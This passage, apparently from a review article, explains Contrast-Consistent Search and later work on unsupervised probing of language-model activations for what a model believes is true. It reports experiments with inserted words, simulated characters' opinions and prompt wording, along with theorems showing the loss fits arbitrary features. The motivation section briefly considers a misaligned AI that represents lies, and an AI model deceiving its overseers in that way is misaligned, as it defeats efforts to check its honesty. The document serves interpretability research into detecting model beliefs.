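The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. On the other five models, CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than the calibrated answers. Almost two thirds of this advantage comes from T5, on which CCS was 12.7 points more accurate. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

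These results show that researchers can recover a useful amount of information about correct answers without labels. But CCS missed much of it, since logistic regression on the same activations was 12.5 points better. CCS reached just 61.7 percent on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that generates text from left to right as current chat models do.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe that has learned only the peculiarities of film reviews should fail on questions about news topics. Burns and colleagues therefore trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. In most cases it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2 percent for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggested that easy questions make good training data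 because the model's activations differ more clearly between right and wrong answers.

The transferred probes did rely on some information about each new dataset, because Burns and colleagues centred the dataset's activations with its own averages. Using such a probe on a single new question would require a collection of similar questions to compute those averages.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS merely copied the model's output. They used a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words, and the pairs that put the label before the review, so the output at the last word should contain little about the label. CCS still classified 93.7 percent of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6 percent for a method based on the model's output. They also found that CCS could stay accurate when misleading text made a model's answers less accurate.

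CCS requires that the model can judge whether a text is true and that it does so while processing the text. The experiments could not guarantee that these conditions hold for other questions. If a model could work out the answer but doesn't, there may be no direction for a probe to find.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually labelled questions better than chance when nothing came before them, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long preceding conversation.

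### Scores instead of probabilities

The probe's outputs look like probabilities, but Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, argued against reading them that way. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The logistic function always rises with its input, and the constant b is the same for both texts, so this happens exactly when

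θ·(φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻) > 0.

CCS therefore answers a question only by comparing the probabilities of its two texts, which can both fall on the same side of the probe's threshold. If the probabilities are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No", they badly violate the consistency rule, but CCS still answers "Yes" and may well be correct.

When Roger repeated the experiments, the probes often confidently classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, on new questions. Their loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from assigning every text a probability of 0.4, although their accuracy remained high. A histogram in the original paper had shown a clean separation between "Yes" and "No", but it used the questions the probe had trained on.

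Fry and colleagues found that confidence could even be misleading when they ran CCS on UnifiedQA with BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about short passages. The probe gave confident outputs but was right 52 percent of the time when it used activations from the model's encoder, whereas it gave outputs close to 0.5 and was right 98 percent of the time when it used activations from the decoder. So a high output from a CCS probe is poor evidence that a particular answer is correct.

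### The top principal component

If only the difference between the two activations affects the answer, researchers might look for a direction in the differences themselves. Burns and colleagues did this with a method called contrastive representation clustering. For each question, it subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. It then finds the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. The sign of a question's difference along that direction determines its answer. As with CCS, the method does not show which sign means "Yes".

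This standard calculation averaged 70.1 percent on the same five models, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. A variant that searches for a direction along which the differences form two clusters averaged 70.2 percent. The top principal component was 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa but 12.3 points worse on T0.

The result may seem surprising, since principal component analysis makes no mention of truth or logic. But on contrast pairs it rewards nearly the same things as the CCS loss. Take any direction, and let A be the position of a "Yes" activation along it and B the position of the matching "No" activation. The top principal component is the direction that maximises the variance of A − B, and

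Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Centring also gives A and B averages of zero, so Var(A) and Var(B) are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. Cov(A, B) is negative when A tends to be high where B is low, so subtracting it rewards directions that give the two texts opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. EleutherAI derived this result for activations with many coordinates.

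The table applies the formula to four invented directions and four questions. The correct answer is "Yes" to two of the questions and "No" to the other two.

| Direction | A for the four questions | B for the four questions | Var(A − B) | Var(A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong truth | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weak truth | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 2 |
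| Topic | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 4 |

The topic is the same in both texts, so A and B are equal and the variance of their difference is 0. If the model represents truth strongly, the variance along the truth direction is 4 and principal component analysis finds that direction. If the model represents truth weakly, the variance is 1 and principal component analysis finds noise instead, even though the truth direction is perfectly consistent.

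Much of the information therefore comes from the pairs rather than from the loss. Fry and colleagues concluded the same after finding that several losses gave similar accuracy. This limits what the success of CCS can show about its logical rule, because any other property with opposite values in the two texts can meet the same conditions. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to show that both methods favour whichever such property is most prominent.

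In its follow-up project, EleutherAI tested the terms of the formula separately, using the models trained to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Averaged over all layers, giving weight to negative covariance made the probes worse, while giving weight to variance improved them. The team had expected the opposite, because variance by itself has no obvious connection to truth. An equal mix of the two, which amounts to the top principal component, had an average AUROC of 0.611, slightly below that of the difference in means, a method that needs labels. The team described all the effects as small.

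### The midpoint-displacement loss

Several losses find useful directions, so it is unclear which features of the activations CCS responds to. Fry and colleagues tried to describe its behaviour with two simpler quantities. The displacement of a pair along a direction is A − B, and its midpoint is (A + B)/2. A good direction should have large displacements, which separate the two texts, and midpoints close to zero.

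Midpoints matter because the logistic function flattens out at both ends. Scores of 1 and −1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 7 and 5 are just as far apart, but they become 0.999 and 0.993, which the CCS loss penalises heavily. Fry and colleagues expressed the trade-off in a new loss,

L = (λ − 1) × average of (A − B)² + λ × average of (A + B)²,

for directions of length one. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, only displacement counts, and the method is essentially principal component analysis. As λ approaches 1, keeping the midpoints near zero becomes more important.

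They tested this loss on five datasets with UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model, treating UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder separately. They first chose λ to match the directions that CCS found. The best values were always between 0.90 and 0.99, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. CCS directions from different random starts had a similarity of only 0.78 with each other, so the new loss is a fairly good description of what CCS does. The top principal component had a similarity of 0.17 with the CCS directions.

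They then chose λ to make the answers as accurate as possible.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8% |
| Top principal component | 73.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% |

The most accurate version of the new loss was 4.5 points better than CCS, but Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose λ, so their method was not fully unsupervised. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. On news topics with DeBERTa, CCS was right 50 percent of the time and the top principal component 82.5 percent. On product reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS reached 94 percent and the top principal component 77 percent. CCS was only about 7 points more accurate than the random directions, a much smaller lead than it appeared to have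 over a coin toss.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each of the two parts of the CCS loss by removing the other. They used activations from layer 16 of Meta's Llama-2-7b and repeated each test with 30 random starts. On five datasets where CCS worked well, its average accuracy ranged from 87 to 100 percent. With only the confidence loss, it ranged from 81 to 100 percent. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60 and 70 percent.

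The confidence loss was originally meant to prevent a probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem prevented this without the confidence loss by fixing the length of the direction and excluding directions along which the training activations did not vary. Accuracy was still poor, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent this constant output.

Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss turns the probe towards directions of high variance. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5. The two probabilities in a pair then sum to about one whether or not the direction has anything to do with the question. The confidence loss steers the probe away from these directions, but it also favours prominent features over faint ones. Schouten and Bloem argued that a better objective would measure consistency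 relative to variance, so that the sum A + B is small compared with A and B.

They wrote this objective in two ways:

- difference: average of (A + B)² − [average of A² + average of B²]
- ratio: average of (A + B)² ÷ [average of A² + average of B²]

The difference simplifies to twice the average of A × B, so it keeps only the covariance part of the formula for principal component analysis. It is also equivalent to the midpoint-displacement loss with λ = 0.5. Applied to the four invented directions, the objectives give these values:

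| Direction | Var(A − B), highest is best | Midpoint-displacement with λ = 0.9, lowest is best | Difference, lowest is best | Ratio, lowest is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong truth | 4 | −0.4 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak truth | 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Noise | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic | 0 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 |

All four objectives find a strongly represented truth direction, but only the variance of A − B ranks noise above a weakly represented one. The ratio is the same for both truth directions because it doesn't depend on how strongly the model represents a feature.

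Both objectives lead to eigenproblems, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Solving one needs no random start and returns a ranked list of directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how well the direction meets the objective. Schouten and Bloem compared the results with CCS on nine datasets, reading activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

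| Dataset and place | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Top principal component | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, answer | 94, 94, 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Product reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Cities and their countries, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another), answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (causes and effects), answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

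The new methods matched CCS almost exactly where it was reliable, and usually scored between its best and worst results where it depended on the random start. At the full stop, the top principal component did little better than chance on product reviews and cities, although the second component would have been 92 percent accurate on reviews and 97 percent on cities. So good pairs are not always enough, and the objective can matter a lot when truth is not the most prominent difference between the two texts.

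The eigenvalues can help researchers find a confound. On product reviews, the first eigenvalue stood out from the rest, as it should if the pairs differ in one respect. Two stood out on COPA, where each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that this direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction identified the correct option 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes.

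So the model did represent the correct answers to some extent, but the pairs also differed in sentiment, and that difference was more prominent. Researchers can use the eigenvalues to spot signs of such a problem without labels, but they still have to inspect examples or check the answers to tell which direction represents truth.

The ranked list is also useful when researchers want several features at once. Schouten and Bloem wrote statements about cities in four versions, with the correct or incorrect country and with or without "not". The top direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether they contained "not".

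### Polarity-aware search and a meaningless marker

CCS checks that a probe treats "Yes" and "No" as opposites, but a probe could pass this test and still respond inconsistently when the statement is reversed. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed polarity-aware CCS to test for this. They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement in their harmful-safe pairs, which gave four texts per pair. They trained an ordinary CCS probe on these texts and compared its four outputs for each pair. They did this to evaluate the probe and the model, not to make CCS more accurate.

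Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". Agreeing with the safe statement should score about the same as rejecting the harmful one, and 0.92 is close to 0.89. Polar consistency averages the squares of such mismatches, giving about 0.001 here, and becomes negative if the preference between the statements reverses when "Yes" changes to "No". The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts or rejects both statements together. It adds the product of the two "Yes" outputs to the product of the two "No" outputs: 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17.

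Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. One dataset had 622 pairs, some made opposite by rewording and others by "not". Another had 625 pairs built around negation. In the control dataset, the meaningless marker "ttt" replaced each "not", so that "Men should not show vulnerability" became "Men should ttt show vulnerability". If the probe depended only on the presence of an extra word, the marker should have about the same effect as "not".

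In the larger models, polar consistency differed by 0.274 on average between the negation dataset and its control, and the contradiction index by 0.322. The differences between the two meaningful datasets were only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes in these models therefore responded to more than the presence or position of an extra word.

But the marker also makes a sentence ungrammatical, which could disturb the activations in ways unrelated to the sentence's meaning. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes. In models whose probes had separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5 percent accuracy, every replacement reduced that accuracy. In small models, the effect on the two measures varied between markers without a clear pattern.

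Even in the larger models, many layers gave weak results. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probes were more than 62.5 percent accurate in about half of the layers and at least 75 percent accurate in 28 percent of them. In smaller models, the probes reached 75 percent accuracy in only 1.6 percent of layers. Models further trained to follow instructions or detect harmful content generally had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

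It is harder to conclude that the models believe the safe statements, because harmful statements tend to be more hostile than their safe counterparts. A probe could separate the two by tone, much as the top direction on COPA followed sentiment. Contradictions were not rare either. The median contradiction index was 0.41 among layers with at least 75 percent accuracy, compared with 0.50 for a probe that outputs 0.5 for all four texts.

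## Why consistency does not single out knowledge

CCS looks for a feature that has opposite values in the two texts of a pair. Truth is such a feature, but so is popular belief. Most people would accept "Are cats mammals? Yes" and reject "Are cats mammals? No", and they would be just as consistent about a widespread misconception. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argued in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022) that this problem was solvable because a model would have few features of this kind.

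### The argument that truth-like features are few

Burns was concerned with a future model that can answer some questions better than any human. If its developers still trained it to predict human text, it would probably represent what a human would say as well as what it takes to be true, and CCS might find either. Burns called both of these truth-like features and proposed a way to tell them apart that depends on four hypotheses:

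1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them by running a method like CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. One of these features is whether the text is actually true.
4. Researchers can identify that feature without labels.

The first hypothesis rests on the idea that a model gains from representing a feature only if the feature often helps it predict text. It is often useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would believe it, but rarely useful to represent whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him. One bit of extra information is enough to choose between two truth-like features, and three bits are enough to choose among eight. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough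 for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

For the fourth hypothesis, Burns credits Beth Barnes with the idea of using questions that no human can answer. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should give a probability close to 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one close to 0 or 100 percent. The problem is harder if the model also represents what a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would say. Burns suggests that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so the lies should be easier to predict from its activations than from an honest speaker's.

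The CCS experiments tested none of this. Burns wrote that they did not show that researchers could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense. The plan also depends heavily on the first hypothesis, because a few bits of information help little if thousands of features fit the CCS loss equally well.

### Any feature of the question fits the loss

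Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself hardly narrows the choice. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains a numeral and 0 if it does not. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" text the probability p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the CCS loss gives:

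- consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- the probe's answer: [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]/2 = (h + h)/2 = h

The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" whenever the question contains a numeral.

| Question | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
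| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is the Sun a planet? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 rules, all with zero loss, and a thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If researchers had only the loss to go on, they would need one bit per question to identify the correct answers, instead of one to three bits in total.

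A real probe's outputs come from the logistic function, which gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The second theorem covers such imperfect probes. For any probe, and any other way of answering the questions, there is a second probe that gives those other answers and has exactly the same loss. The second probe replaces both probabilities p with 1 − p on every question where the answer has to change. If the original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from 1. The confidence loss also stays the same, provided researchers use its symmetric version.

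Neither theorem shows that training would produce such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear. A probe receives activations rather than questions, so a linear probe can follow a rule on new questions only if the activations encode the rule's answers linearly. On a small training set, though, a linear probe can fit almost any rule. Each activation of GPT-J contains 4,096 numbers, and 1,000 questions give only 2,000 activations, so some linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the training questions into two groups, even though most of these divisions follow no pattern that would carry over to new questions.

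Farquhar and colleagues concluded that what CCS finds depends on its inductive biases, the factors that lead training to one solution when several fit equally well. The prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure can all contribute. CCS could still find knowledge. The theorems remove a reason to expect this, and only experiments can show what CCS finds in practice.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a left-to-right model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 random starts and reported every resulting probe, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss. For comparison, they also took the top principal component of the differences and sorted the differences into two clusters with k-means, a standard method.

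The first experiment used contrast pairs made from film reviews. Each review was followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to both texts, and the other half had "Shed" added to both. Without the extra words, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the extra words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. The top principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy.

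The model still represented the sentiment. In a plot of the activations, examples grouped most prominently by inserted word, and within those groups by sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues also report that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. The inserted words had less effect in some settings. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla, so the principal component mostly followed it, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the inserted word. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected by the inserted words, although some of its CCS probes still learned them.

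### Why the inserted word does not cancel

This result seems impossible at first because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so subtracting one from the other should remove that word, as it removed the topic in the earlier examples. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also give both texts the same probability, so its consistency loss would be high.

This happens because the model must also represent a combination of the inserted word and the answer word. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The second is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The third is the product of the first two.

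| End of the text | Activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The "positive" texts average (1, 0, 0) and the "negative" texts (−1, 0, 0), so centring removes only the first coordinate. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one then gives (0, 0, 2) for "Banana" and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed". The second coordinate cancels, as expected, but the third differs according to the inserted word. The two texts in every pair have opposite third coordinates, so a CCS probe that uses this coordinate can have a low loss. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h equal to 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed".

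Apart from its sign, the third coordinate is the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which depends on whether they match. No linear probe could compute it from the first two coordinates alone, because the matching and mismatching texts have the same average, (0, 0), in those coordinates. The model itself has to represent the combination. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives a general version of this explanation and cites evidence that models represent the XOR of any two features.

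It is less clear why a model would represent such an arbitrary combination. It may be useful in general, since any yes-no function of two features is a weighted sum of the features, their product and a constant. A weaker interaction would also be enough, such as representing the answer word slightly more strongly before "Banana" than before "Shed". Suppose the values are 3 and −3 before "Banana" and 2 and −2 before "Shed". The averages across the two cases are 2.5 and −2.5, so centring leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for "Banana" and −0.5 and 0.5 for "Shed". The difference between the two texts is then 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so its sign identifies the inserted word.

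Researchers can't solve this by removing all such combinations, because truth has the same form. A text is true when its answer word matches the correct answer to the question, so the feature CCS should find is the XOR of the answer word and the correct answer. The loss does not distinguish this combination from the one with "Banana", so CCS is more likely to find whichever is more prominent.

### Alice's opinions

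Few real datasets contain random words at the end of each text, but many contain opinions. In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt gave Alice's verdict, chosen at random, and then a second speaker's answer, "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, at every layer tested, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict and largely failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several repetitions in the instruction-trained T5.

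The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues warned that they might only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. If Alice says "positive", the text that ends in "positive" both agrees with her and repeats the word, so the two explanations predict the same answers on every text in the experiment. Either way, the probes missed the sentiment, so the result still counts against CCS as a way to find knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that models store the beliefs of simulated characters in the same form as their own.

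The third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never giving Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to choose the correct topic from two options, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt began with three solved examples. In the modified version, Alice got both company examples wrong, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "Company". Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which group of answers meant "true", so that a probe could be right about those topics and wrong about companies.

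Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice, giving the wrong topic for companies. They did well on everything else, so they had not failed to learn the task. The rest gave the correct topic for companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting points. The top principal component and k-means stayed accurate on companies. On the original T5, the CCS probes seemed mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, but there was no effect on the instruction-trained T5.

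This experiment is ambiguous because the last line of each text was a report that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and given the examples, Alice would name the wrong topic. A probe that detected whether that report was true would therefore also match Alice's answers. The result may also be specific to the model, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three others, where CCS was highly accurate with either prompt.

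### Three wordings of the same question

Researchers might hope to avoid these problems by leaving characters and odd words out of their prompts. But they still have to choose some wording, and Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary choices matter as well. They used TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, in three versions:

- The default prompt gave a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false.
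- The literal prompt first gave instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths.
- The professor prompt gave the same instructions but presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially the top principal component and k-means, were more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default prompt. Because the literal prompt helped too, the improvement did not depend on the professor character. On the original T5, most results were close to chance whatever the wording. Farquhar and colleagues argued that an instruction to read questions literally should not affect a method that detects knowledge, and that researchers have no principled way to decide which wording is best.

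The instructions might change what the model works out rather than what the probe finds, because a model might not evaluate an answer carefully unless the prompt calls for it. Laurito and colleagues later repeated the test on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements, and their results make this explanation less likely, at least for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
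|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A linear probe trained with labels was equally accurate under all three prompts, so the information about truth was available to such a probe each time. The wording of the prompt mainly affected whether unsupervised methods could find that information.

### Prominent features in ordinary data

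Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether features already present in a dataset have the same effect as inserted ones. Their *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* summarises the experiments, which *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports in full. They used Llama 3.1 8B and datasets that can be classified in two ways. For instance, statements in a dataset of political claims differ in both truth and political leaning, and comments from a public forum differ in toxicity and a second property. The prompt stated clearly which property they wanted.

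Most methods found the more prominent property (political leaning in the first dataset, toxicity in the second) whatever the prompt asked for. They did well when the prompt asked for that property and poorly when it asked for the alternative. These methods included CCS, the top principal component, and some that used only the model's written answers. Combining several principal components avoided this problem in the first dataset but not in the second.

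Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some of the unsupervised methods learned to separate maths from politics. Whether a question is about maths is a rule like h in the first theorem, so the failure it allows occurs even on data without inserted words. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture was not very realistic. Unsupervised methods also performed poorly on a more natural task, separating safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, even with equal numbers of each. This was partly because of features such as answer length.

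Researchers could see the failures in these experiments because they had the correct answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns that such a failure might go unnoticed in a real application, where people use an unsupervised method because they have no reliable labels.

### Whether a model represents many beliefs

All these features are candidates alongside truth and human opinion. Burns could answer that many of them are easy to rule out. A feature that separates maths from politics is not truth-like in any useful sense, and a stricter set of logical rules might exclude it. For example, there is no reason to expect a probe for "Banana" to follow the logic of "and" and "or".

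Farquhar and colleagues accepted that better rules might exclude the most trivial features, but expected the beliefs of simulated people to remain. A person's beliefs are roughly consistent, so simulated beliefs can satisfy every rule of logic that a model's own beliefs satisfy. They also disagreed that there would be few such features. To predict text from the internet, a model could use features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and for various superstitions.

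The disagreement is about what a model represents without being prompted. Burns had already accepted that mentioning a person could create a feature for that person's beliefs, and the prompts in the Alice experiments mentioned one. These experiments show that a single prompt can make a competing feature prominent, but not how many such features a model represents on an ordinary question. Farquhar and colleagues support their expectation mainly by arguing that these features would be useful.

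### Random probes and twenty perpendicular ones

One way to count truth-like features is to search for them repeatedly, as Burns proposed. Roger ran a version of this search on UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy.

Some of the results favoured CCS. Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets, and it was almost as accurate as separate probes for each one. CCS had therefore found something the datasets share, rather than a different quirk of each. But untrained probes with random directions averaged about 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The convention of reversing a probe's answers when fewer than half are right raises this figure, and Roger recommended that researchers compare CCS with random probes instead of a 50 percent baseline.

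Burns replied in the comments that the gap was still large. Raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent cuts the error rate by a factor of five, from 25 percent to 5. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Later tests by Fry and colleagues partly supported both sides, since random directions did worse than in Roger's tests but were still not far behind CCS.

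Following an idea from Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, Roger searched for more than one direction by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the previous ones. When the probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it was 92 percent for the first probe and 91 percent for the second. Combinations of good directions are often also good, so Roger estimated that researchers would need at least 20 bits of information to identify the right one, many more than Burns had expected.

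Burns agreed that CCS does not find a unique direction but questioned whether the 20 directions were different features. If they divide the texts into the same two groups, they are equivalent for finding out what is true. Roger gave an example in the discussion. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, −1). The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to each other, yet each classifies every text correctly. With thousands of coordinates, there could be thousands of such directions for one feature.

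The accuracies also limit how much the real probes could disagree. If one probe is wrong on 8 percent of the questions and another on 9 percent, they can give different answers to at most 17 percent. It would be hard to learn much from those disagreements, because people know the answers to all these questions. A feature for the truth and a feature for what a human would say should both do well here, so their accuracies would not distinguish them.

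Roger also removed the direction of the difference in means between true and false texts from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50 percent. Removing the direction that CCS had found hardly changed the accuracy, so CCS had missed much of the linearly available information. Burns took the fall to 50 percent as a sign that the model has only one truth-like feature after all, and suggested using CCS to sort the texts into two groups and then taking the difference between their averages.

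But another commenter pointed out a less interesting explanation for the first result. In the example, the difference in means is (2, 2, 2), and removing it turns every activation into (0, 0, 0). More generally, the removal makes the two groups' averages equal, as LEACE does, so one would expect accuracy close to chance for almost any property, whether or not the model has a single feature for it. Neither the 20 directions nor this removal shows how many truth-like features there are.

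The probes could also be sensitive to how a text ends. On GPT-J, CCS became much less accurate when Roger added a neutral phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of the texts, although probes trained with labels were unaffected. Reading the activations eight layers earlier reduced the problem, possibly because the last layer mainly contains what the model needs to predict the next word, so its activations change when the ending does.

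The last dispute was about the high loss of some CCS probes on new questions, which Burns thought mattered less than accuracy. Because CCS needs no labels, researchers can include the questions they care about in the training set, even questions that no human can answer. The probe then doesn't need to generalise to new questions, but a low loss on the training questions is still compatible with any set of answers.

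### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, relies on the fact that a distraction such as "Banana" is the same in both texts of a pair, while truth is opposite. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. The answer word and the truth of the text should cancel, leaving what the texts share.
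2. Sort these averages into clusters with a standard algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Centre and rescale the "positive" and "negative" activations separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS, or find the top principal component, on the results.

In the example with three coordinates, the average of the two activations is (0, 1, 0) for every "Banana" pair and (0, −1, 0) for every "Shed" pair, so the pairs form two clusters. All the "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster have the activation (1, 1, 1), so subtracting their average leaves (0, 0, 0) and removes the combination that misled CCS. The subtraction does not remove truth, because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews, so its "positive" texts are sometimes true and sometimes false.

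Laurito and colleagues used Mistral-7B to repeat the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, averaging the results over 50 probes. The percentages are for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
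| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

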